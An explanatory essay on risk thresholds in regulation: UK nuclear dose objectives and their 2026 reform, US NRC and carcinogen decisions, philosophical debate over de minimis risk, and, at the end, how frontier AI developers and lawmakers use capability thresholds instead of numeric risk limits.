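Some objectives have also become stricter without new evidence of danger. ONR's predecessor lowered several in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, and ONR has acknowledged that "reviews of risk estimates" did not prompt the change. A target that follows the industry's performance will tighten each time companies improve, even if the remaining risk is already very low. According to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1987), an earlier assessment level for people off the site, first published in 1979, was 0.17 mSv a year, more than eight times the later objective.

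This evidence is better at showing that designers and inspectors overdo precautions than at showing what the 0.02 mSv objective costs. In his discussion of the objective, Fingleton writes that it has "substantial cost implications" but gives no estimate, and neither reactor example involves a company trying to meet it. The taskforce also withheld the supporting evidence for its case studies so that people would speak openly. However, ONR wrote in a separate document that it knew of cases where the industry's or regulators' reading of the law had led to disproportionate outcomes.

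### The Nuclear Regulatory Review's case against the objective

Fingleton's main argument is that the objective is more than a hundred times lower than the average person's yearly dose. The comparison is correct, but it does not show an error in the derivation. If one in a million is the right boundary and each sievert carries a 5% risk of death, then 0.02 mSv is the right dose, however much radiation people receive from other sources.

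Fingleton comes close to rejecting the second. He notes that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, acknowledges uncertainty about health effects at low doses and warns against using very small doses to predict numbers of deaths. HSE based its risk boundaries on actual death rates, so comparing those boundaries with a cautious estimate of radiation risk makes radiation look worse than other hazards. This is a better argument than the comparison with natural radiation, but it produces an alternative figure only if somebody can say how much the linear model exaggerates the risk.

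He also points out that Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for public doses of no more than 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year. British environmental regulators use similar figures. *Radiological protection of people and the environment*, a set of government principles, gives planning limits of 0.3 mSv a year for a new source and 0.5 mSv for discharges from a whole site. These figures are ceilings, and under ICRP's system operators below them must still reduce doses where reasonable, whereas ONR's objective was supposed to be a floor. Comparing 0.3 mSv with 0.02 mSv therefore exaggerates how much stricter Britain is, except where designers treat the objective as a ceiling.

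The taskforce wanted the government, rather than ONR, to decide which nuclear risks are tolerable, because tolerability depends on how much society values the benefits. Fingleton estimates that each reactor at Hinkley Point C, the station under construction in Somerset, could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. ONR cannot count this benefit in individual decisions, but HSE wrote in 2001 that a government could properly do so.

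Two of the recommendations would change the legal duty itself:

- The government should direct regulators to treat any broadly acceptable risk as ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". Operators now have a duty to make cheap improvements even below the boundary, and this would largely remove it.
- The government should replace the test of gross disproportion with one of proportion. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, traces this proposal to a 2011 judgment in which Lord Mance called the existing test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the law. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding.

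The second change could matter more to neighbours and workers than any dose figure, because an operator could probably refuse any safety measure whose cost clearly exceeded its benefit.

### The government's response and its critics

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, supported the reforms but kept most of the existing system. Ministers promised that an expert panel would report by June 2026 on how the nuclear industry should apply "tolerable" and "broadly acceptable", and that regulators would revise their guidance by December. They also promised to define gross disproportion in legislation by the end of the year, after a consultation. Defining the test is a smaller step than abolishing it, although a loose enough definition could have much the same effect.

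The government called 0.02 mSv "overly conservative" but ruled out changes to the linear model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework of three bands. With the model and the framework fixed, the panel could do little to explain why the figure was too conservative. Separately, COMARE (2026), the committee that advises the government on radiation and health, lists a subcommittee formed in December 2025 to review cancer risks at low doses.

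Other critics are concerned about the regulator that will apply the new standard. The government plans to give ONR a legal objective to support economic growth, climate policy and national security. Barristers writing in 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) question how much the reforms will reduce regulatory independence. According to a second 39 Essex Chambers article, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, some risks that would now stop a licence application may become acceptable.

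ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, sits on the panel that oversees the reforms. The panel reports to the Prime Minister's office and two cabinet ministers, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). At a forum with campaign groups, Finnerty said that ONR broadly welcomed the taskforce's recommendations. His position is awkward because ONR must now help to deliver a policy of building reactors while remaining free to refuse a reactor. Supporters can answer that a regulator that never considers the harm from delay will also make bad decisions, since the gas burned in the meantime harms people too.

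Andy Stirling and Philip Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, have long argued that Britain supports civil nuclear power partly to maintain the skills and suppliers it needs for nuclear submarines. If they are right, the case for tolerating more risk near power stations cannot rest on clean electricity alone. Fingleton lists defence among the benefits that the government should consider when it defines tolerable risk. But someone who lives near a power station might accept a risk for cheaper power and not for submarines.

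### ONR's proposed figure of 0.1 millisieverts

In February 2026 the government, regulators and industry had already agreed nine principles for applying ALARP in a more proportionate way, as ONR's *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) describes. ONR then published its draft guidance on 27 July, before it had received the findings of the panel on tolerability that were due in June. In the consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed these changes to its lower boundaries:

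| Exposure | Old objective | Proposed figure | Calculated risk at the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People off the site, normal operation | 0.02 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year | 5 in a million a year |
| Employees who do not work with radiation, normal operation | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.5 mSv a year | 25 in a million a year |
| People off the site, design-basis faults | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 5 in a million per event |
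| People on the site, design-basis faults | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 25 in a million per event |

Design-basis faults are the failures that engineers design a plant to withstand. The objective for employees who work with radiation would stay at 1 mSv a year.

ONR would also rename the objectives "regulatory focus levels". The draft tells inspectors not to seek further improvements below these levels, and adds that they "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". The new name removes one source of the misunderstanding, but designers will still have an incentive to treat the figure as a target, because meeting it will end an inspector's questions. A cautious designer may now aim for 0.1 mSv instead of 0.02 mSv.

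ONR's draft repeats HSE's boundary of one in a million a year and defines the focus level as the edge of the broadly acceptable band, but on the linear model the new off-site figure of 0.1 mSv corresponds to five in a million. To justify the difference, ONR refers to the doses around existing and modern sites, how accurately they can be measured, and the legal duty to restrict exposure, rather than to a revised estimate of radiation risk. It keeps the lower boundary for deaths from accidents at one in a million, so a neighbour's routine exposure could carry five times the risk at which ONR stops pressing for better protection against accidents.

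That inconsistency would matter more if the risk were larger. Five in a million a year is still half the benchmark of 1 in 100,000 that HSE adopted for new nuclear stations after the Hinkley Point inquiry. The money at stake is also modest. Suppose 1,000 people near a station each receive 0.1 mSv a year, and the operator could reduce this to 0.02 mSv for 60 years:

1,000 people × 0.08 mSv × 0.00005 per mSv × 60 years = 0.24 deaths prevented

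HSE's method values this at about £640,000, so with a disproportion factor of 10 the operator might have to spend £6.4 million. That is very little for a station that costs tens of billions of pounds. The calculation supports ONR's view that its inspectors should concentrate on other things, but suggests that relaxing the figure will not by itself make British reactors much cheaper. The operator would still have its legal duty, and would have to make the reduction if the work cost only £500,000.

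The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR expects to publish the final version in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). ONR intends to update the risk figures once it has the panel's findings, so the 0.1 mSv figure may change.

### American safety goals and the 2026 proposal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose its own benchmark in 1986 by comparing nuclear power with the risks Americans already faced. Its policy statement on safety goals holds that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death, or to the local population's risk of death from cancer. Using the NRC's approximate figures for existing risks, the goals work out as follows:

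- **Accidental death:** 5 in 10,000 a year × 0.1% = 1 in 2 million a year, averaged over people within a mile of the site
- **Death from cancer:** 2 in 1,000 a year × 0.1% = 1 in 500,000 a year, averaged over people within ten miles

At a risk of 5% per sievert, the cancer goal corresponds to 0.04 mSv a year, between ONR's old figure and its proposed one. The American goal is looser than this suggests, because it applies to an average over ten miles and people near the fence can receive a much higher dose, whereas ONR's figure applies to any person off the site.

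The NRC uses simpler measures to apply the goals to reactor designs. One is that the yearly chance of a large release of radioactive material before people can leave the area should be no more than 1 in 100,000. A plant that just meets this limit also meets the goal for accidental deaths if the release would kill no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile (1 in 100,000 × 1 in 20 = 1 in 2 million).

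Defining the goals as percentages of existing risk makes them easy to explain, since a plant that meets them barely changes anyone's overall risk. But it is an odd way to limit the risk from a plant, because the same 0.1% would permit a more dangerous reactor if deaths from road accidents or drug overdoses rose.

American plants have had to keep routine doses within legal limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a duty similar to ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, with final rules due by November 2026. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping the ALARA requirement but keeping its dose limits and the linear model.

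The decision to keep the model disappointed its opponents. Devanney's *Reconsidering LNT*, a highly critical commentary, quotes the NRC's finding that there is "insufficient evidence to refute" the model. It argues that cells repair radiation damage, so a dose spread over a year should do less harm than the same dose received at once. The NRC answers that repair would create a threshold only if it worked perfectly at low doses. This answers the claim that there is a safe dose better than it answers Devanney's point about time, because imperfect repair could still make small doses less harmful than a straight line predicts.

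By keeping the linear model, the NRC makes it harder to justify dropping ALARA, because the model implies that even doses below the legal limit add risk. On that model, someone who received the public limit of 1 mSv every year for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 3.5 in 1,000, 35 times the lifetime cancer risk that EPA presumes acceptable from an air pollutant. Actual doses around American plants are far lower, and the NRC can reasonably argue that reducing them further is poor value. ONR makes a similar judgement at 0.1 mSv a year, but British operators below that dose must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

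## What the thresholds have in common and whether the reasons for them hold

The table lists the main thresholds from strictest to loosest, both per year and per lifetime. It counts a lifetime as 45 years for OSHA's benchmark and the British ceiling for workers, and as 70 years for the rest.

| Regime | Who it protects | Yearly risk | Lifetime risk | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, livestock drugs | People who eat the meat | 1 in 70 million | 1 in a million | Floor |
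| EPA, air pollutants (lower figure) | As many people as possible | 1 in 70 million | 1 in a million | Goal, and trigger for further rules |
| NRC, reactor accidents | Average person within a mile | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 29,000 | Goal |
| Dutch rules on hazardous sites | People at home | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | Ceiling |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | Workers and the public | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | Floor |
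| EPA, waste sites | Highly exposed person | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Trigger for clean-up |
| EPA, air pollutants (upper figure) | Most exposed person | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Presumed ceiling |
| OSHA, toxic substances | Worker exposed for a whole career | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Trigger |
| HSE, limit for the public | People near a plant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 140 | Ceiling |
| HSE, limit for workers | Workers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 23 | Ceiling |

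The British floor adds up to 7 in 100,000 over a lifetime, which is 70 times FDA's floor and close to EPA's ceiling for air pollutants. EPA could therefore be close to forbidding a risk that British inspectors would normally leave alone.

The British ceilings are also higher. When all the figures are converted to yearly risks, HSE's limit for workers is 45 times OSHA's benchmark, and its limit for the public is about 70 times EPA's. The two countries use the same numbers, but the American ones are per lifetime and the British ones are per year. In each country, the ceiling for the public is 100 times the lowest figure, and the figure for workers is ten times the ceiling for the public. The most likely explanation is that officials in both countries preferred round powers of ten.

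Although the British ceiling is 45 times OSHA's benchmark, British workers do not necessarily face 45 times the danger. Their employers must keep reducing risks even below the ceiling, and OSHA's limits can allow more risk than its benchmark. For example, the British ceiling is only 4.5 times the risk that OSHA estimated at its benzene limit.

Converting EPA's upper-bound cancer risks into HSE's measure, the chance of dying, widens the gap between the two agencies' ceilings. If EPA's method overstates a chemical's risk tenfold, and half the people who get the cancer die of it, a person at EPA's ceiling has a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of dying from the chemical. The British ceiling for the public is then 1,400 times as high as EPA's, rather than 70 times.

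Comparisons with recorded deaths need similar care. British construction workers die in accidents at a rate of about 1 in 50,000 a year, almost the same as OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 45,000. But the construction figure counts actual deaths and leaves out disease, while the true risk from a chemical that just reaches OSHA's benchmark may be several times lower than the benchmark.

### What US agencies did in 132 decisions

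Agencies do not always act at the risk levels they announce. To find the levels at which they did act, *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) examined 132 federal decisions about carcinogens in which an agency had estimated the risk before deciding what to do. The estimates covered the lifetime risk to the most exposed person, the number of people exposed, the expected number of cancers per year, or some combination of these. The study took the estimates at face value because officials had relied on them in deciding.

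Agencies acted on every chemical that posed a lifetime risk to the public above 4 in 1,000. Below that level, the number of people exposed explained little about which chemicals they regulated. In 58 cases with figures for both risk and population, the exposed groups ranged from 9,700 people to 230 million, and agencies were not clearly more likely to regulate when the group was larger. The expected number of cancers explained much more about whether they regulated.

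| Expected cancers | Lifetime risk above which agencies always acted | Lifetime risk below which they almost never acted |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The most, with the whole country exposed | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

A chapter by Travis and Richter in *De Minimis Risk* (Whipple, 1987), a collection of papers from a 1985 workshop, defines "very few" as less than 0.1 cancer deaths a year. That is fewer than seven deaths over 70 years, so if everyone exposed faced a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, the group could number up to 70,000.

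Between the upper and lower levels, agencies regulated a risk if controlling it cost less than $2 million for each life saved, and otherwise left it alone. This finding is based on only 23 chemicals, but it is close to EPA's guidance at the time, which suggested a limit of $1.5 million.

Travis and colleagues report that when EPA declined to regulate elemental phosphorus plants, it wrote that "this relatively high risk might well have led to a decision to regulate" if it had considered only the most exposed people. The small expected death toll and the cost of control weighed against regulation.

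The pattern looks neat partly because the researchers drew the lines after seeing the decisions. It also describes mainly one administration. Only six of the decisions they used to draw the lines predate 1980, and every decision not to regulate a risk below the lower line came after 1983. They write that before 1980 officials generally treated one in a million as the negligible level whatever the size of the population. The data also leave out hazards that no agency ever assessed.

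Other studies give limited support. Two more chapters in Whipple's collection found similar patterns, but they probably relied on many of the same decisions. Daniel Byrd and Lester Lave's chapter found that agencies might or might not regulate lifetime risks between about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. Sadowitz and Graham (1995) cite the 1987 review as evidence that population size and the cost of control affect decisions about smaller risks to varying degrees. EPA's 1989 benzene rule also fits the pattern, though it is only a small test on later decisions. EPA tightened controls on coke by-product plants, whose risks were above the upper level, and imposed no new controls on ethylbenzene and styrene plants.

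### Everyday risks and changes too small to notice

Past practice cannot show whether a floor is justified. An early argument that it is came from Cyril Comar, who directed environmental assessment at the Electric Power Research Institute, the research body of the US power companies. In a 1979 editorial in *Science*, which Whipple reprinted, he proposed four rules:

1. Eliminate any risk that brings no benefit or is easy to avoid.
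2. Eliminate any risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year or more, unless its benefits are clearly overriding.
3. Ignore "for the time being" any other risk of about 1 in 100,000 a year or less.
4. Study the risks in between, and compare the risk of acting with the risk of not acting.

His upper figure equals the ceiling HSE later set for the public. His floor is ten times HSE's and about 700 times FDA's.

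Comar justified low thresholds by how little risks of that size change a person's chance of dying. In 1975 an American child aged one to four had a 1 in 1,425 chance of dying within the year. An extra risk of 1 in 100,000 would have raised that chance by 1.4%.

The regulators' floors make even less difference. HSE's figures are 35 years of life lost to a fatal accident and 15 to a fatal cancer. On those figures, someone who faces an accident risk of one in a million every year for 70 years loses 21 hours of life on average. A lifetime risk of one in a million of a fatal cancer shortens life by about eight minutes on average. At HSE's ceiling for the public, the average loss is about three months.

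These averages combine many people who lose nothing with a few who lose decades. Comar conceded that the victims of a one-in-a-million catastrophe "have a 100% chance of harm". Someone deciding for themselves cannot know whether they will be a victim, so they can reasonably ignore an average loss of eight minutes. A regulator deciding for a whole country can be fairly sure that some people will die, so this argument is much weaker when a government uses it.

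Comparisons with familiar dangers have a different weakness. People choose many everyday risks, such as driving, and benefit from them, but a plant's neighbours may neither choose its risks nor benefit from them. Joseph Fiksel, another contributor to Whipple's collection, wanted to distinguish risks people choose, risks they accept in a negotiated agreement and risks others impose on them. Joshua Menkes and Scott Frey objected that using tolerated risks as a benchmark assumes "that what is, ought to be". Their objection also applies to ceilings, since HSE based its limit for workers on the most dangerous jobs of the time.

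Natural hazards might seem a better benchmark, because nobody profits from imposing them. In 1978 the physicist Alvin Weinberg and a colleague proposed limiting added radiation doses to the amount by which natural radiation varies between US states. People don't consider this variation when they decide where to live. It was about 0.2 millisieverts a year, which Travis and Richter convert to a lifetime cancer risk of 1.5 in 10,000.

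Travis and Richter then applied the same method to other pollutants. Variation in outdoor formaldehyde gave a risk of about 1 in 100,000, and variation in indoor radon gave about 2 in 1,000, which is 200 times as high. Paul Milvy of EPA tried the method on national death statistics and got thresholds that differed a thousandfold, depending on which deaths he counted and how he allowed for trends. Judging partly from his own experience, Milvy thought analysts look for a method whose answer is "consistent with the analyst's own subjective value system". Kelly's complaint that one in a million is arbitrary therefore also applies to these calculated alternatives.

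### Saving regulators' time

Whipple, who also worked at the Electric Power Research Institute, argued for a floor mainly because agencies have limited staff and the supply of very small risks is "virtually inexhaustible". He pointed out that even under the Delaney Clause, nobody seriously proposed banning every food that contains one or two radioactive molecules. A published floor would let companies predict which risks agencies will ignore, and would spare scientists from judging risks that they cannot measure. He suggested calling such risks too low a priority to regulate, which avoids saying to whom they are acceptable.

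He described a 1984 calculation by two British radiation scientists, Roger Clarke and A. B. Fleishman, that turned this idea into a number:

1. People do not normally change their decisions because of a yearly risk of death of one in a million.
2. A person may be exposed to many sources of radiation. Dividing the figure by 100 to allow for this gives 1 in 100 million a year for each source.
3. Regulators should ignore a source only if everyone's doses from it also add up to no more than about one sievert. British guidelines valued avoiding that much exposure at £2,000, while even a simple analysis cost between £1,000 and £10,000. Studying such a source would probably cost more than it could save.

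Unlike most arguments for a floor, the third step compares the cost of examining a risk with the most that examining it could achieve. The second step gives a figure close to FDA's, since 1 in 100 million a year adds up to 0.7 in a million over 70 years. The British and American floors would therefore be consistent if the British one covered all of a person's small risks together and the American one covered each substance separately. But HSE applies its bands to one plant or activity at a time.

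A floor saves time only if regulators can easily tell that a risk is below it. FDA's exemption for food packaging meets this condition, because a company needs to know only how much of a substance enters the diet and that it is not a known carcinogen. For an air pollutant, EPA must first estimate emissions, exposure and potency, which is most of the work of assessing the risk. The potency estimate may also change later, as it did thirtyfold for ethylene oxide.

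Byrd and Lave preferred to have no floor on risk. They wanted each agency to rank possible safety measures by cost per life saved and work down the list from the cheapest. An agency could then deal with a very small risk if removing it cost almost nothing, as Comar's first rule also requires. But ranking takes time too, and to limit the work they suggested that agencies begin their own studies only for groups of more than 100 workers or 500 members of the public. Some cut-off seems unavoidable for an agency with a fixed budget, although it can be a population size, as here, instead of a probability.

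The time saved is no argument for a ceiling, because regulators have to study and enforce a ceiling.

### Many small risks and large populations

If 330 million people each face a lifetime risk of one in a million, we would expect 330 deaths over 70 years, or about five a year. If they each face a risk of one in a million per year, we would expect 330 deaths every year. Two chapters of Whipple's collection give nearly identical death counts for the smaller US population of the 1980s, but one is 230 per year and the other is 236 over 70 years.

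A floor on individual risk ignores this toll. A yearly risk of one in a million to 1,000 people would cause one death in a thousand years on average, yet the floor treats it exactly like the same risk to a whole country. Whipple thought this would lead agencies to misuse their resources, and suggested a floor that falls as the population grows:

| People exposed | Yearly risk to ignore | Expected deaths at the top of the range |
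|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 years |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 a year |
| The whole country (230 million) | 1 in 10 million | 23 a year |

Even on this scale, an agency could ignore 23 deaths a year from a national hazard. But setting the same limit on total deaths for every population would be unworkable. Menkes and Frey calculated that a limit of one death in a thousand years would allow each person a risk of one in a million a year in a population of 1,000, but only about 4 in a trillion in a population of 250 million.

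David Doniger, the NRDC lawyer, made the opposite objection, asking why people's protection should depend on "how many neighbors he or she has". Milvy replied that applying the one-in-a-million threshold to small groups would stop essential work, since sawdust alone probably puts a carpenter's risk above it. But carpenters are paid and choose their trade, so the reply doesn't apply to someone who lives beside a smelter. Doniger and Whipple can both be right, because Whipple was discussing which risks an agency can skip, and Doniger was discussing the highest risk anyone should bear. An agency has good reason to consider population size when it decides which risks to skip, but that is a poor reason to raise the maximum risk it allows for any individual.

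Small risks also accumulate for one person. In both the British and the American figures, 100 hazards at the floor add up to the ceiling for the public. Whipple wrote that it would "hardly be comforting" if no chemical in drinking water posed a risk above 1 in 10 million a year but there were a million such chemicals. If each posed that much risk, together they would kill about one person in ten each year. Menkes and Frey added that each agency sees only the hazards in its own field, so no official may notice the total.

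The usual calculations exaggerate this problem. Adding a hundred upper-bound estimates gives a total much higher than the true risk is likely to be, and nobody lives beside a hundred factories. For a single substance that reaches people by several routes, Whipple expected one or two routes to account for most of the exposure. The objection still holds for a person who faces many sources, and it applies to any ceiling that covers one plant at a time. The most direct answer is to divide the total among sources, as Clarke and Fleishman did.

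According to Whipple, Richard Ayres argued at the 1985 workshop that a floor would give "an undeserved moral legitimacy" to creating small risks. This criticism is strongest against floors that ignore benefits, such as the one Fiksel defended, under which a risk below the line needs no justification "no matter how slight the anticipated benefits". Comar's first rule avoids the problem, and so does the British duty to take cheap precautions even when the risk is broadly acceptable.

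### Adler's case against any cut-off

The legal scholar Matthew Adler rejects thresholds for individual risk more generally. In *Against 'Individual Risk'*, he argued that regulators should look to the number of deaths a hazard causes, or to another measure that reflects how many people it affects. He later examined several major moral theories in *Why De Minimis?* (2007) and found little in them to support treating a risk differently because its probability falls below some line.

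He began with theories that judge a policy by its expected effect on people's welfare. If p is the probability of some harm, the value of the policy is:

p × (expected welfare if the harm happens) + (1 − p) × (expected welfare if it does not)

As the probability p of a harm falls, the harm counts for less, but it never stops counting. Suppose 330 million people each face a yearly risk of death of either 0.9 or 1.1 in a million. The expected toll is 297 deaths a year in the first case and 363 in the second. A regulator with a floor of one in a million would ignore all 297 deaths but might act on the 363.

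Adler argues against a cut-off even in theories based on rights, because a tiny risk can still wrong someone. In his example, a person seeking thrills exposes someone else to a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the victim has surely suffered a wrong. On his account, most small risks are permissible because the activity brings enough benefit.

He illustrates this with a polluting process that kills ten people a year and saves $70 million compared with a cleaner one. If each death counts as a loss of $6 million, the savings exceed the harm by only a sixth, which is not enough for someone who thinks killing needs a much stronger justification. With a hundredth of the deaths and the same savings, the process might be permissible. If the savings also fell to a hundredth, it would be wrong again, even though no individual's risk exceeded one in a million.

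Philosophers still disagree about whether small risks can be ignored. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, also hold that a threshold for ignoring risks has no place in a theory of how people should decide. Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defends ignoring some small risks, but his "normic" measure of risk is not a probability. On this measure, a risk is small if the harm would require very abnormal circumstances. That may explain why people don't think about a fatal crash on a short, familiar drive. It gives little support to a regulator's threshold of one in a million, because that threshold is a probability and a cancer from routine pollution need not involve anything abnormal.

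Adler accepts that officials have limited time and that a cut-off may be a useful shortcut. But he argues that calculating whether a shortcut is worth using takes more work than the full analysis it would replace, and he finds no accepted theory that solves the problem of telling good shortcuts from bad ones. He also doubts that cut-offs help courts to control officials, because checking a risk assessment is far harder than checking whether a car is doing 55 miles an hour.

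The first of these difficulties matters less in practice than in theory, because an agency does not have to justify a floor in advance. It can analyse a sample of the risks it skipped, see how many it could have reduced cheaply, and move the floor if it finds too many. The Benzene decision shows that courts can at least force an agency to produce an estimate, even if they cannot easily check it.

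Adler's main argument counts against ceilings as well as floors. A fixed ceiling can forbid an activity with enormous benefits because its risk is slightly too high, yet permit a nearly useless one whose risk is just below the ceiling. HSE reduces this problem by allowing exceptions and by requiring further precautions below the ceiling. EPA must ignore benefits when it decides whether the risk from an air pollutant is acceptable, so the objection applies more strongly to its ceiling.

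### Fair shares of risk

Fairness is an argument for a ceiling on individual risk, but not for a floor. Suppose one factory exposes 100 people to a lifetime risk of death of 1 in 100, and another exposes 10 million people to a risk of one in a million. We would expect one death from the first factory and ten from the second. A regulator who looked only at total deaths would deal with the second factory first, and might leave the first alone if controlling its risk was expensive. A ceiling would protect the 100 people even though few deaths are expected among them.

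Adler points out that a welfare calculation can give extra weight to people who are badly off, which would protect such a group without a fixed ceiling on risk. But regulators would have to agree on the weight, and officials could adjust it to reach the answer they wanted. A ceiling is cruder, but a factory's neighbours can check whether the published risk estimate exceeds it.

Some philosophers have tried to derive a threshold from the risks that people impose on each other. Every driver endangers other drivers to about the same extent, so each person's risk might seem a fair exchange for the risk they impose. On this view, a risk is unfair only if it exceeds the ordinary level. Adler replies that drivers are compensated by the benefit of driving, not by knowing that others are in equal danger. If a shared activity brought its participants almost no benefit, their equal risks would not make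 it worthwhile.

His reply also supports a higher limit for workers, who are paid for the risk, but it does not explain why a neighbour who gets nothing from a plant should accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. Paying neighbours or cutting their electricity bills would address the unfairness more directly than a lower limit, but money cannot compensate someone who has died.

Travis and colleagues proposed that agencies openly adopt the pattern found in the 132 decisions they studied: always act on risks above the upper level, generally leave alone those below the lower level, and act on those in between if saving a life costs less than $2 million. This would protect the most exposed people, take account of the total number of deaths and save officials some work. But the levels come entirely from what agencies had already done, so Menkes and Frey's objection applies here too. An agency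 that had tolerated too much risk in the early 1980s would go on tolerating it.

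## What AI developers and lawmakers use in place of a numerical risk limit

As of October 2026, no government or leading AI company appears to have set a numerical limit on the risk of death from frontier AI. Companies instead promise extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, and the law mostly requires them to publish and keep those promises. Some companies and lawmakers use numbers of deaths, but only to set a threshold for an event's severity, not to limit its probability.

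At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless they reduced it adequately. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27 countries and the EU announced that they would define such thresholds too. The companies' agreement let them base a threshold on a model's capabilities instead of an estimate of risk, and most did so.

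### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. HSE's limit for major industrial sites fits this definition because it combines a severity (50 deaths) with a frequency (1 in 5,000 a year). For AI, the paper suggests limiting how much a system may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage, but it leaves the figures for both the increase and the damage blank.

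A capability threshold describes what a model can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes one for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A company can test for this, for example by giving volunteers related tasks with and without the model.

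Such a test doesn't measure the probability of death, which also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get the model and how well society can respond. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk estimate. ONR also limits radiation doses rather than risk itself, but it can convert a dose into a risk of death, and there is no agreed way to do that for AI capabilities.

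### Using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds in three steps:

1. Decide how likely a given harm may be.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the path from an AI system's abilities to the harm and estimates how likely each step is.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

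As an example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator lets a new AI system add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts think that 10 groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each must obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it. Without the system, a group has a 1 in 100 chance of completing each step, so its chance of completing all three is 1 in a million.

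| Effect of the AI system | Each group's chance of success | Added yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the chance at one step | 2 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Doubles the chance at two steps | 4 in a million | 3 in 100,000 |
| Doubles the chance at all three | 8 in a million | 7 in 100,000 |

The first system just meets the limit, so the regulator would set the capability threshold at substantial help with two or more steps. A company could still release the second system if its safeguards stopped nine in ten groups from using it, which would cut the added risk to 3 in a million.

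The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If 100 groups a year attempt an attack, even the weakest system exceeds the limit tenfold, and testing the system can't show how many groups will try. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although a group skilled enough to obtain a pathogen is probably better than average at growing it. Touzet and colleagues write that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies between steps.

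Koessler and colleagues accept that current risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant information is split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on possible attackers. A company that wants to release a product also has a reason to underestimate the risk. They suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

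For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, and they want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. They still favor choosing the number early, because a company without one can look at its results first and then decide that those results are acceptable. A common unit would also show whether a company is spending heavily on a small cyber risk while neglecting a larger biological one. They think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the number.

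The proposal would at least force companies to state their assumptions. But changing the method of estimating risk altered FDA's permitted doses of cattle drugs more than changing the risk limit did, and the same could easily happen with AI. A regulator that set the limit but let the company choose the risk model would control only part of the result.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI commit to

Anthropic has moved away from an absolute standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", but it did not define "acceptable" numerically.

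Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. In version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July, it explains that the old policy applied whatever its rivals did, and that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise them.

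Under the recommendations, developers should make a "strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate. For the weapons threshold above, they should argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm", but Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase in probability would be significant. The policy's threshold for automated research does include a number, but it measures ability and cost rather than danger. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

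Anthropic's argument about rivals is reasonable for a company acting alone, but it would be a poor argument for a regulator, which can bind every company at once. HSE does not let a chemical works exceed the ceiling on risk just because a competitor's plant is worse. Anthropic itself thinks outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would be the best way to put its recommendations into practice.

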